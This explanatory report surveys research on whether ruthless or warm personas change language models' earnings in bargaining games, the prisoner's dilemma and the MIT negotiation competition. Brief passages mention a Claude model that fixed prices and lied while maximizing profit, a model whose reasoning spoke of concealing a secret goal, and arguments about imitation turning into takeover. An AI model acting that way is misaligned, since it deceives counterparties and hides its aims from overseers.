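# Ruthless personas in strategic games: do language models told to be selfish or cutthroat win more, or only sound as if they do?

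## What a ruthless persona is and how to tell whether it works

A ruthless persona is an instruction that makes a language model play as a selfish, competitive, cunning or cutthroat character. It is usually a sentence or two of plain English in the prompt, the text a developer or user gives the model before it starts to write. Since 2024, researchers have added such sentences to price negotiations, auctions, simulated businesses and the prisoner's dilemma (a game, explained below, in which two players each choose between a private advantage and a joint one) and recorded what the model earned. The question is whether the model earns more with the persona than without it, or mainly talks differently.

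People already use language models for contract negotiation, trade coordination and online commerce, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). If a one-sentence instruction to be ruthless raised earnings, every buyer and seller would have a reason to add it, but if it only soured the tone, whoever added it would lose deals. Whether the instruction works also bears on an older argument about AI risk, over whether a prompt alone can turn an imitator of text into something that pursues a goal by whatever means work best.

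Ruthless prompts differ a good deal. Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to be "cunning and sly" in its plan to spend less, and then added: "Humiliate your opponent as much as possible. Insult them." Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, described a cutthroat negotiator who pushes hard to outdo the opponent and to spend as little as possible. The "unyielding" seller in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) is told to refuse almost every offer and to praise its own position. A model can add insults as a matter of style without moving the price, but refusing an offer is a move in the game, so a model that obeys that order to the letter will lose deals by design.

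### A persona as an imitation

In pre-training, the first phase of its training, a language model learns from a vast stock of books, articles and web pages to predict which word is likely to come next. According to *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), the most plausible continuation of a prompt that describes a character is whatever readers would expect from someone who fits the description. A well-trained model therefore produces that, drawing on the novels, screenplays and biographies in its training text. The model keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows the range as the conversation continues.

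If the description includes a ruthless negotiator, that character would plausibly open with an extreme demand, sneer at the reply and threaten to walk out. Some of that is sound bargaining, and some is what scriptwriters give villains because audiences enjoy it. Writing a plausible continuation does not involve selecting the lines that earn the most money.

Commercial models then go through post-training, in which developers reinforce helpful answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from the AI company Anthropic, proposes that this phase mostly refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the model can already simulate. In one of its examples, a model states a goal that is only part of a role. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 what made it different from other assistants, and wrote the start of its private reasoning, which mentioned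 not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a goal typical of AIs in disaster stories, making paperclips, and then gave the user an ordinary, harmless answer. They find it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's post-training had encouraged this goal.

Some writers fear that imitation could tip over into the real thing. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate several of their arguments in order to rebut them, and three come close to the present subject:

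- David Krueger's argument starts from simplicity. "Do X as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "do X as a human would", so a learner that watches competent people may pick up the simpler rule and then optimize without limit.
- Gwern Branwen imagines a model that takes its own recent text for the opening of a story about a superintelligence and continues the story, takeover included. (He thinks this plausible enough to discuss, which is less than likely.)
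- Eliezer Yudkowsky's point is that a system able to simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain machinery for such reasoning, and the machinery might conclude that its ends require control over humans.

In reply to Krueger, Cohen and Hutter argue that a learner clever enough to take over the world would also be clever enough to tell human planning from optimal planning, since no person in its data has planned optimally. They reply to Yudkowsky that a planning routine only outputs a plan, and that he has not shown what would carry it out. Their reply to Branwen is the most relevant here. They argue that a human author does not know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation of the author's story would contain no strategy that the author couldn't have written.

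That reply is less conclusive for haggling than for world conquest, because people do know how to haggle. The training text contains good negotiators as well as bad ones, so a model imitating a ruthless bargainer could well imitate a competent one. Cohen and Hutter also defend only systems that imitate. Today's models have been trained a great deal further by reward, and Marks and colleagues leave open whether such training adds goal-directed behaviour that no simulated character accounts for. They mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to maximize a business's profits, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations, which is more than a change of tone. Shanahan and colleagues concede that once role-play has real effects, through email for instance, the line between playing a self-interested agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". A refusal made in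 character still ends a negotiation. The theory of imitation therefore gives a reason to suspect that a ruthless persona will be mostly talk, but the only way to find out is to measure how much money it makes.

### Payoff, price and win rate

In *performed maximization*, the model adopts the tone and demands of someone who wants everything, without earning more than it would have otherwise. In *effective maximization*, the model earns more than it does under a neutral instruction, averaged over all games, including the failed ones. Readers can't tell the two apart from the transcript alone, because an effective maximizer may be rude or charming.

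The average has a simple structure when a failed negotiation pays nothing. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERMS-Bench*, a test suite for bargaining models, use this identity to separate two skills:

expected payoff = probability of a deal × average gain when there is a deal

Toughness tends to push the two factors in opposite directions. For example, suppose a seller owns an object that cost 40 to make, and a buyer will pay at most 60. A deal divides the difference of 20, called the surplus, between them. The same model plays the seller many times, first under a neutral prompt and then under a ruthless one.

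| Invented figures | Neutral seller | Ruthless seller |
|---|---|---|
| Price when they agree | 50 | 54 |
| Games that end in a deal | 95% | 60% |
| Seller's gain per deal | 10 | 14 |
| Seller's average payoff, all games | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Buyer's average payoff, all games | 9.5 | 3.6 |

The ruthless seller gets a better price every time it sells but still earns about 12% less overall. To break even at a price of 54, it would have to close 68% of its games (9.5 / 14). If it can close only 60%, it needs a price of nearly 56. The seller's share of the combined earnings rises from half to 70% even though its own income falls, because the buyer's income falls much more. Measuring share instead of income would therefore make the persona look successful.

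Win rate is even more misleading. Suppose a seller "wins" when the price is above the midpoint of 50, and the analyst excludes ties and failed deals. The ruthless seller then wins 100% of the counted games, while the neutral seller, who always settles at 50, never wins. Win rate can also mislead in auctions, where a bidder can win the object by paying more than it is worth.

Published studies score failed deals in different ways, so their tables need to be read with care. Bianchi and colleagues exclude ties and failed exchanges from the win rate, but also report the average payoff over all games. Jeon and colleagues count both a failed negotiation and a sale at exactly 50 as draws, although the sale gives each side 10 and the failure gives them nothing. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* reports three measures separately: the share of games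 with a deal, the share of surplus that the buyer takes in those deals, and an overall reward. Zhang and colleagues do much the same, and divide every gain by the surplus available in that game so that large and small bargains count equally. On their scale, the neutral seller in the example scores 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 and the ruthless seller scores 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42.

Some deals are not worth making, though. When the buyer's limit is below the seller's cost, any price leaves at least one of them worse off than no deal. Zhang and colleagues include such games on purpose and count agreement in them as a failure. This especially matters for ruthless personas because a stubborn character loses nothing by refusing when refusal is correct. A test with many of these games will therefore make the persona look better than it is, while a test with none will show only the losses from its refusals.

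### The prisoner's dilemma

Haggling mixes talk and money. The prisoner's dilemma strips most of the talk away. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or to defect, and the points depend on both choices. With the numbers that researchers commonly use, player A's points first, the game looks like this:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
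| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does, getting 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A persona that makes a model defect in a one-shot game therefore raises its payoff against any given counterpart. But if both players reason this way and defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

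Repetition changes this, because the other player can respond to earlier moves. Tit for tat, for example, is a program that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds, a player who always cooperates with it earns 30 points. A player who always defects earns 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The defector beats tit for tat 14 to 9, but earns less than half of what cooperation would have brought. A player who knows which round is last does best by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth, which earns 32 points. If the game has no fixed end, always cooperating with tit for tat earns more than always defecting when the chance of another round exceeds one half.

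A selfish instruction helps a model only if the model scores more points, and the score depends heavily on the opponent. The number of defections measures only how faithfully the model followed the instruction.

### What a fair test compares

To test whether a ruthless persona works, the same model has to play the same game with that persona, with a baseline prompt, with only an instruction to maximize its payoff, and with an opposite persona. It also has to play against several kinds of counterpart, so that the test can show whether its play changes depending on whom it faces.

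Baseline prompts should be read closely because few are neutral. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), the base prompt for both the buyer and the seller of a car includes the line "Making a deal is important!" A ruthless persona added to that prompt might earn more simply because it counteracts the push towards agreement. In the baseline used by Bianchi and colleagues, the seller is already told to maximize the price and the buyer to minimize it, so the cunning persona mostly changes an agent's manner rather than its goal.

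Comparing a cutthroat persona with a bare instruction such as "maximize your payoff" separates the effect of the character from the effect of the goal. If both earn the same, the character added nothing. The bare instruction may also earn nothing extra. Bianchi and colleagues gave a GPT-4 buyer a spending limit about ten times the seller's cost, and it answered the opening price with a *higher* one in 41% of trials, compared with 11% for a buyer with an ordinary limit. Telling the buyer to be "self-interested" made no significant difference. They used a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, so the blunder is weak evidence about current models, but the same test could be run on any of them.

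Testing an opposite persona helps show whether a gain comes from ruthlessness or from having any persona at all. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 by default tended to propose the midpoint of the last two offers, and perhaps almost any instruction that disrupts this habit would raise its payoff. If a warm persona gains as much as a cruel one, cruelty doesn't explain the gain. The evidence for ruthlessness is much stronger if the cruel persona gains, the warm one loses and the baseline falls between them. Jeon and colleagues designed their study to allow this comparison. They compared competitive, selfish and cunning personas with cooperative and altruistic ones, a desperate one that begs, and a control with no persona. Research on human bargainers, cited by Bianchi and colleagues, doesn't give a reliable prediction, because it finds that anger can improve a bargainer's result but carries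 considerable risk.

Most studies let one language model bargain with another. Zhang and colleagues object that a good result may then reflect a weak opponent, and nobody can tell without knowing what the opponent wanted or how it chose its moves. They instead use six versions of a program with known rules. Four versions vary whether the program responds mainly to the agent's recent moves or to its own hidden limits, and whether its messages give reliable hints about its stance. The fifth makes noisy offers, and the sixth plays hardball. Among the 13 models tested, the leading ones nearly always reached a deal where one was possible, but differed in how much surplus they took. A ruthless persona could therefore help such models almost only by getting them a better price, and it could lose them many deals.

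The remaining question is whether the model adapts. Qian and colleagues programmed an agent that adapts by explicit rules. For each trade it could propose, the agent multiplies its own gain by the estimated chance that someone will accept, then proposes the trade with the highest product. After each acceptance or refusal, it discards beliefs about the other players that no longer fit. It therefore demands more when more is available, without any persona.

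The prisoner's dilemma allows the same check with three fixed opponents: one that always cooperates, tit for tat, and one that always defects. A simple adaptive player could defect in the first round, cooperate in the second, and by then know which of the three it faces. From the third round on it exploits the pushover, cooperates with tit for tat and defects against the defector. Over ten rounds with each, the points come out as follows:

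| Strategy | Always cooperates | Tit for tat | Always defects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 50 | 14 | 10 | 74 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| Adapt after two rounds | 48 | 29 | 9 | 86 |

Unconditional defection beats unconditional cooperation in this line-up, so a study that compared only those two would report that ruthlessness helps. If a second tit-for-tat player joins the line-up, the cooperator beats the defector by 90 points to 88, and the adaptive player scores 115.

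## Cunning and competitive personas in price haggling

Bianchi and colleagues ran one of the early tests of a ruthless prompt on NegotiationArena, an open-source platform they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024. Two language models exchange messages and formal offers, and software tracks what each player owns. In the persona experiment, GPT-4 played against itself, and the first player always had plain instructions. The second had either no persona, the cunning prompt quoted earlier, or an order to fake desperation: "Supplicate and beg to get more resources." Each version of the second player played three different games 80 times.

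### Insulting and begging

The games differ in what a player loses by refusing:

- In the resource exchange, one player starts with 25 units of X and 5 of Y, and the other with 5 of X and 25 of Y. Each wants the largest total. Every unit counts the same, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and a player who never trades keeps all 30 units.
- In the ultimatum game, the first player has $100, and the two take turns proposing a split for up to eight rounds. If they never agree, both get nothing.
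- In the buy-and-sell game, a seller offers an object that cost 40 ZUP (an invented currency) to a buyer who will pay up to 60. They have ten turns, and if they fail they lose the 20 ZUP they could have divided.

The persona mattered most in the ultimatum game. Without one, GPT-4 almost never got more than half the money as second player, apparently because it didn't ask for more. In a sample of its private reasoning, it calls half the money "a very generous initial offer" and accepts. In one game, the cunning version responded to a 50–50 offer with insults and a demand for at least $70, and ended up with $65. The cunning version got more than its opponent in 82% of the games that had a winner. But it averaged about $49 over all its games, roughly the same as the version without a persona, because some games ended with no deal.

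If the cunning player's deals had all been worth $65 to it, as in the sample, its average of $49 would mean that about one game in four collapsed. Its opponent would then average about $26, roughly half of what it earned against a polite GPT-4. On those assumptions, the insults lowered the opponent's earnings without raising the cunning player's. Bianchi and colleagues report that both personas raise win rate and payoff in every game, but their figures for the cunning ultimatum player fit only the claim about win rate.

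The buy-and-sell game left less room for improvement because GPT-4 buyers without a persona already paid an average of only 41 ZUP across different sellers, which gave them 19 of the 20 ZUP available.

Pretending to be desperate worked better than insulting the opponent. In Bianchi and colleagues' headline result, it raised a player's payoff by about 20% against standard GPT-4. Insults and pretended desperation are opposite approaches, yet both got more out of the same opponent, so it is hard to credit the gains to ruthlessness itself.

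The cunning and desperate prompts both give the player an extra goal. In the ultimatum game, players are ordinarily told only to negotiate a split. The cunning prompt adds that the player should get more than its opponent, and the desperate prompt adds that it should get more dollars. No player was given such a goal without a persona, so the goal alone might have produced much of the gain.

The opponent's behavior may also explain the results. GPT-4 tends to split the difference, so players who ask for a lot, politely or not, get more. In a separate buy-and-sell experiment, Bianchi and colleagues also found a strong correlation (0.72) between the opening price and the final one. If the first player offers $50 and the second demands $70, a first player who splits the difference moves to $60, whether the second insults or pleads. If this explanation is right, both personas worked by making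 GPT-4 demand more from an opponent that gives way easily, and the insults were unnecessary and did harm by ending some negotiations.

The other side's alternatives may also matter. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes an experiment on people in which Sinaceur and Tiedens found that anger won concessions only when the other side had poor alternatives. In the ultimatum game, the other side gets nothing without a deal, but a shopkeeper with other customers waiting can more easily let a rude one leave.

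### Seven personas and six models

The best evidence for a persona that earns more comes from Jeon and colleagues' November 2025 buy-and-sell study. It used the same game as NegotiationArena, with the same cost of 40 and limit of 60. A 2024 workshop paper, *Mimicking Human Emotions*, had already tried the same seven personas on four GPT models. Jeon and colleagues used six models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), all from 2024 and so well behind the current ones. Six models with seven personas make 42 possible players. If every seller met every buyer once, there would be 1,764 rounds. The study has 1,737, so nearly every pairing seems to have played exactly one round.

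| Persona | Seller's average price | Seller wins | Seller draws | Buyer's average price | Buyer wins | Buyer draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 55.96 | 65% | 4% | 46.38 | 63% | 4% |
| Cunning | 55.08 | 64% | 5% | 47.04 | 62% | 2% |
| Selfish | 51.57 | 51% | 5% | 49.04 | 55% | 4% |
| Control (no persona) | 47.54 | 33% | 9% | 50.99 | 48% | 8% |
| Desperate | 47.50 | 44% | 5% | 46.74 | 61% | 3% |
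| Cooperative | 43.88 | 16% | 3% | 52.39 | 42% | 9% |
| Altruistic | 43.63 | 15% | 8% | 52.33 | 44% | 9% |

All three ruthless personas beat the control in both roles, and both kind personas did worse than the control, as one would expect if toughness itself improves results.

The competitive persona roughly doubled the seller's income, even allowing for failed deals, so it counts as effective maximization by this report's standard. Draws include every failed deal, and competitive sellers drew only 4% of their rounds. Even if all those draws were failures that earned nothing, a competitive seller still made more than 15 ZUP per round above its cost. The control seller made less than 8, even if none of its draws was a failure.

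But the prices look odd. When sellers won, the average price was 59.53, almost exactly the most a buyer was supposed to pay. Competitive sellers must often have sold for more. If the rounds they lost ended at the usual price for a buyer's win (41.35), the rounds they won averaged about 63, more than the object was worth to the buyer. The game allowed this because the buyer had 100 ZUP to spend. Sellers also made mistakes. Gemini 1.5 Flash sold at 40.07 on average, including its few sales above 50, so its average price in the rounds it lost must have been below its own cost.

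A seller who is paid 63 for an item that cost 40 has earned 23, so the income counts. But some of it came from counterparts that accepted prices beyond their own limits. A buyer who kept to a limit of 60 would have refused, and a competitive seller who kept demanding 63 would have earned nothing.

Jeon and colleagues report that competitive and cunning sellers did best against altruistic and cooperative buyers, with very high win rates and prices. These soft buyers made up about 29% of the rounds and raised the competitive seller's average price, which was 8.4 ZUP above the control's. But the competitive seller almost certainly gained against other buyers too. To account for the whole difference, soft buyers would have had to pay it about 29 ZUP more than they paid the control seller, and the entire range between cost and limit is only 20 ZUP.

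A real market may contain fewer altruists and more competitive opponents, and competitive opponents cancel part of the advantage. Jeon and colleagues estimated each persona's contribution with a statistical model that predicted the price from the players' models and personas. A competitive seller raised the predicted price by 7.3 ZUP, and a competitive buyer lowered it by 2.7. If both sides adopt the persona, the seller keeps a smaller advantage, and the buyer only reduces the loss.

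The choice of model mattered as much as the choice of persona. Sellers' win rates ranged from 15% to 65% across personas, and from 5% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 68% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) across models. GPT-4 Turbo won only 8% of its rounds as a seller, and its results varied least with the persona. Replacing a weak negotiator with a stronger model would have helped at least as much as giving it a rude persona.

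### Why competitive beats selfish, and begging beats neither

The selfish character earned less than the competitive one as both buyer and seller, even though it sounds like the one most focused on maximizing its own gain. The sellers' win rates differed by 14 points over about 250 rounds each, which is unlikely to be due to chance. The buyers' gap is smaller and might be partly due to chance.

The descriptions of the two personas may explain this result. Jeon and colleagues' competitive negotiator opens with an extreme demand, presses the other side to concede quickly and wants to come out ahead. Their selfish negotiator cares only about its own interest, ignores emotional appeals and concedes only for a good reason. The competitive description thus gives the model tactics to use on the other player, while the selfish one mostly gives it values, along with a respect for logic and efficiency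 that might lead it to settle for a reasonable offer. Tactics help more than attitude against opponents who follow the opening price. The cunning persona, which is also given tactics (exaggeration and misleading claims), finished close behind the competitive one.

This explanation fits the earlier result that a GPT-4 buyer described as "self-interested" still raised the seller's price to its own disadvantage. It is still a guess, because the personas differ in several ways at once. Testing it would require a selfish persona with an instruction to open high and a competitive persona without one.

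Acting desperate worked about as well for buyers as acting cunning or competitive. Desperate buyers paid 46.74 on average, less than cunning buyers and only 0.36 more than competitive ones. This agrees with NegotiationArena, which also gave the persona to the buyer in its buy-and-sell game. Desperate sellers won more often than sellers with no persona but got the same price, 47.50.

The wording of the prompts may explain why pity appeared to work for buyers but not for sellers. In the sample game that Jeon and colleagues print, the desperate seller is told to beg in order to lower the amount it has to *spend*, an instruction that only makes sense for a buyer. The seller opens at 80, pleads that it is on its knees, threatens to default on its loans and ends up at 50, which splits the surplus equally. The competitive buyer had resolved to ignore the emotional appeals, but accepted 50 partly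 for fear that the seller might walk out.

### Bargainers that will not close

The ruthless characters in Jeon and colleagues' game closed nearly all their deals, but in other experiments, tough characters with similar descriptions closed few, if any.

Noh and Chang (2024), in *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, gave GPT-4 Turbo a high or low level of one of the Big Five, the standard personality traits in psychology. Low agreeableness was the closest to a ruthless persona, and the prompt described it with words such as "aggressive", "competitive" and "hardheaded". In 1,000 games, the players had six rounds to divide $100, and 36% of the games ended with nothing for either side. The disagreeable persona was among those that most often failed to reach a deal, and it never reached one with a copy of itself. When it did reach a deal, it got more than almost any other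 personality. Against a highly agreeable opponent, it averaged $67 when it made the first offer and $59 when it made the second. Counting failed games, the personalities that earned the most were the ones that failed least often.

In a further 500 games, the players divided ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. One player valued each apple at $1 and each crepe at $3, the other did the reverse, and both valued each banana at $2. Splitting every pile evenly gives each player $30. Giving each player the whole pile they value most and halving the bananas gives each $40. Agreeable characters found such trades more often, and disagreeable characters lost most of the advantage they had in the earlier games when they closed a deal. According to research that Vaccaro and Curhan cite, agreeableness similarly hurts human bargainers when there is only a fixed sum to divide, but not when both sides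 can gain from a trade.

Of these multi-issue games, 130 reached the last round, where a player who cares only about its own payoff should accept anything above zero, since refusing brings nothing. In 64 of the 130 games, or 49.2%, the player refused anyway. (Noh and Chang's overall agreement rate of 89% implies 55 failures, not 64, so one of the figures is slightly off.) This rate covers all ten personalities, including the gentle ones, so it can't be blamed on ruthless prompts. It shows that GPT-4 Turbo often punished bad offers at its own expense, a tendency that an instruction to be hard builds on.

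More recent work attributes the failures to agents not accepting deals. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that disagreeable GPT-4o agents moved away from their opening offer in 90% of runs, nearly as often as agents without a persona (95%), but accepted a deal in only 1% of runs, compared with 37% without the persona.

Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026) saw the same with anger in *Deal Me Maybe*. Five models, the newest from 2025, negotiated prices for 350 real products, with the buyer and the seller each given one of five emotions or none. Angry buyers closed 0.39% of their negotiations, compared with 15.33% for buyers with no emotion and 28.91% for happy buyers. All three rates are low partly because the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost in half of the negotiations, so the right result was no deal. Angry buyers also closed almost none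 of the other half, where a deal was possible.

The sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast per round for an angry buyer as for one with no emotion, but the angry buyer still ended 87% of the negotiations by rejecting the offer. In NegotiationArena, by contrast, the counterpart's concessions were enough to make a hostile manner profitable in at least some games.

Angry buyers closed just as few deals when Luca and colleagues removed the text that accompanied the word "anger" and kept only the emotion's name, so the label alone was enough to produce the effect. The removed text told the agent to resist requests for a discount and stress the product's value. That is odd advice for a buyer, and it may have contributed to the result when it was included.

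Angry sellers are a fairer test, because the advice suits them. They closed 5.9% of their negotiations, compared with 12.3% for sellers with no emotion, but their markup over wholesale cost in those deals was higher, at 17.8% compared with 12.8%. Their income, estimated as deal rate times markup, was about a third lower.

The most extreme example is the unyielding seller in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. It faced buyers played by GPT-5.4, a much stronger model than any above, and closed about 7% of the negotiations. In those deals, a GPT-5.4 buyer told to reason at length got only about 3% of the surplus. The seller therefore earned about 6% of the available surplus across all negotiations. A seller that always closed and split the surplus evenly would have earned about eight times as much.

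Some tests favour the hard bargainer. In a refund dispute in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), buyers high in agreeableness gave up more than 40% of their demand, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%. The agreeable buyers reached agreement in 90% of cases and the disagreeable ones in 70%. If buyers who reached agreement received their final demand and the rest received nothing, disagreeable buyers would average about 63% of a full refund and agreeable ones about 54%. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) likewise found that agreeableness lowered GPT-4's scores as both buyer and seller in simulated disputes, although no personality trait predicted the scores of people in the same kind of dispute.

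But in the simulated job interviews of *SOTOPIA-S4* (2025), highly agreeable candidates reached a deal in 95% of cases, while disagreeable ones never did. Nearly identical persona descriptions have thus led one bargainer to gain from being tough and another to never reach a deal.

### An aggressive face

A persona can also be given as a picture. In *Kiss up, Kick down*, Sun, Lee and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, pictures of fantasy characters and told them to play as the character shown. The models first rated each of the 5,185 pictures for aggressiveness from 1 to 7. Their ratings were much like people's, with weapons, bared teeth and covered faces raising the score and smiles lowering it.

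The models then played four rounds of the ultimatum game against an opponent with fixed behaviour, which accepted every proposal. For each step up the scale of aggressiveness in the picture, Haiku claimed about $1.66 more of the $100 for itself, and GPT-4o claimed $0.86 more. The opponent's own offers began as equal splits and later left the model only a quarter of the money. Both models accepted these bad offers more often when they had a more aggressive picture, though the effect was very small for Haiku. This is the opposite of what one would expect from a fierce character.

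Sun and colleagues suggest that a character who makes unfair offers may come to regard such offers as normal. Whatever the cause, accepting was the profitable choice, because refusing the $25 would have earned nothing and would not have changed the opponent's later offers. The aggressive Haiku earned more by acting out of character, while the hard bargainers that refused to sign stayed in character and earned nothing.

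In a second experiment, two copies of the same model each saw both pictures. The lowest amount that GPT-4o accepted now rose when its own picture was fiercer, as expected of a tough character. Haiku's fell, so it again demanded more but settled for less. The two pictures together explained under 3% of the variation in what Haiku accepted. Aggressive opponents also made worse offers, which lowers the minimum that any player can be seen to accept. This weak result on an old model supports only the claim that harsh demands and a firm minimum don't necessarily go together.

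Sun and colleagues found a clearer effect in how GPT-4o treated its opponents. It claimed about $5 less against opponents with the fiercest kind of picture than against those with the mildest, although the pictures contained no information about what an opponent would accept. When GPT-4o itself had the fiercest kind of picture, it claimed an average of $68.90 against the mildest opponents and $63.77 against the fiercest. When it had the mildest kind, it claimed $57.11 against the mildest opponents and $51.77 against the fiercest.

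## Warm and dominant agents in the MIT negotiation competition

In the earlier haggling experiments, researchers wrote the personas. For the MIT AI Negotiation Competition, held online in February 2025, Michelle Vaccaro, Michael Caosun, Harang Ju, Sinan Aral and Jared Curhan invited the public to write the best negotiating prompt they could. Many entrants assumed that a ruthless bot would do best, according to Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

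The organizers published the results in PNAS in 2026. The competition had 278 participants, whose agents played 180,098 negotiations. An early preprint gave about 120,000, roughly the number in the final round. The format follows Robert Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma tournaments, according to MIT Sloan's press release on the paper, *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated a job contract, a rental contract and the price of a used chair. Every agent met every other agent twice in each exercise, once on each side, so no agent could do well by drawing easy opponents.

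In the chair exercise, the seller can return the chair to a shop for $40, and the buyer can get a similar one for $120. Any deal therefore divides a surplus of $80. An agent earns the difference between the price and its fallback, or nothing if the talks fail. The job and rental contracts cover several issues that the two sides value differently, so both can gain by trading concessions. If those talks fail, each side gets 500 points out of a possible 3,500. Agents reached deals in 63% to 75% of negotiations, depending on the exercise.

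The organizers judged agents on their own earnings, both sides' combined earnings, how good an impression they made and how quickly they finished. A ruthless agent could therefore earn the most money and still lose the competition because it made a bad impression. Of the four measures, only an agent's own earnings bear on whether ruthlessness is profitable.

### Scoring the prompts

The organizers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model than the one that played the games, rate each final prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly, sympathetic and understanding of the other side's needs, and dominance meant being assertive, firm or forceful about one's own needs. The instructions emphasized that a prompt could score high on both, either or neither. One of the organizers also rated a random fifth of the prompts, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's, at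 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Neither scale measures ruthlessness. A ruthless prompt should score high on dominance and low on warmth, but so might a dry technical one. The examples in the definition of dominance include advice on making the first offer, using one's fallback as leverage and answering counteroffers, so a prompt full of sound technique could score high without any aggression. Low warmth could mean cruelty, or just that the prompt's author didn't mention politeness. One entrant's whole prompt was "Be the worst negotiator possible", and it scored 0 on both scales.

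To find out what each trait was worth, the organizers fitted the same equation to each exercise:

predicted payoff = base + (value of one point of warmth × warmth score) + (value of one point of dominance × dominance score)

The equation estimates how much more an agent earned for each extra point of warmth, compared with agents of equal dominance. It does the same for dominance among equally warm agents. A similar equation predicts the chance of a deal. Putting scores of 0 and 100 into the published payoff equations gives these averages, with failed negotiations included:

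| Type of prompt | Table | Chair | Job contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither warm nor dominant | $31 | $19 | 1,443 points | 1,652 points |
| Dominant, not warm | $29 | $25 | 1,495 points | 1,619 points |
| Warm, not dominant | $43 | $25 | 1,666 points | 2,104 points |
| Warm and dominant | $41 | $31 | 1,718 points | 2,071 points |

Warmth raised payoffs in all four exercises. Dominance had a statistically reliable effect only in the chair exercise, one of the two price negotiations, where it raised payoffs as much as warmth did. Agents with dominant but not warm prompts earned about 30% more there than agents whose prompts had neither trait, so one trait that ruthless prompts usually include did help in that negotiation. The organizers found that the effects of the two traits add together, with neither trait strengthening or weakening the other.

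It is unclear why dominance helped in negotiations over the chair but not over the table. Entrants had revised their prompts between rounds, and those who entered both had made them more dominant and less warm. This is a guess, but by the later round "dominant" may more often have meant skilled.

### Closing more deals and earning more from each

Warm agents earned more overall because they closed more deals. They earned less per deal than cold agents in three of the four exercises, and for the chair there was no clear difference. The trade-off is clearest in the rental. The equations predict that an agent with neither trait closes about 51% of its negotiations and earns about 2,840 points per deal. A fully warm agent earns about 180 points less per deal. Since an agent earns only 500 points when a negotiation fails, the warm agent can match the other's average score by closing 55% of its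 negotiations. Its predicted rate is at least 63%, even allowing for rounding in the published figures.

Comparing results per deal also makes cold agents look somewhat better than they are. An agent that drives away demanding counterparts closes mostly with ones that concede easily, so its deals have better terms. A warm agent also closes with difficult counterparts, which lowers its average.

Dominance had the opposite effect. A fully dominant agent earned about $8 more per chair deal than one with no dominance, or a tenth of the surplus, and about 56 points more per job contract. Any gain per deal for the table or the rental was too small to distinguish from chance. Dominance also reduced the two sides' combined earnings in the multi-issue deals by less than 1%.

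Walsh reports that aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms but were also more likely to reach an impasse. The equations suggest that a lack of warmth caused the impasses, because after controlling for warmth, dominance has no reliable effect on the chance of a deal in any of the exercises. Dominance did lengthen conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. Still, an agent could apparently press its own interests hard without losing deals, as long as it stayed friendly.

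The organizers then added the counterpart's scores to the equations. In the chair exercise, an agent earned about 6 cents more for each point of its own dominance and about 5 cents less for each point of its counterpart's. If everyone became more dominant, the gains would nearly cancel out, much as they did between competitive buyers and sellers in Jeon and colleagues' study. With warmth, by contrast, agents also earned more when their counterpart scored higher. In the table exercise, a point of the counterpart's warmth was worth more than twice as much to an agent as a point of its own.

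These figures are averages over very uneven results. Together, the two scores explain between 0.2% and 1% of the variation in payoffs across negotiations. A user who changed only the warmth of a prompt would need hundreds of negotiations to notice the difference reliably.

A bigger problem is that entrants wrote their own prompts instead of being assigned them at random. They knew that the competition rewarded a good impression, so the more careful entrants may have written prompts that were both warmer and better in other ways. In that case, the gains linked to warmth in the equations would have come from the entrants' care. The same doubt arises wherever people choose their agent's manner, as they did in an interview before Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a marketplace run by AI agents.

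An experiment can avoid this by adding one instruction to an otherwise unchanged agent, as *Cooperate to Compete* (2026) does in a conquest game where players also make deals. When told to negotiate aggressively, the agent won 30.9% of its games, up from 22.2%. Chance alone would produce a difference this large only about one time in forty. The agent accepted 51.5% of offers outright, down from 68.5%, but still closed about 95% of its deals.

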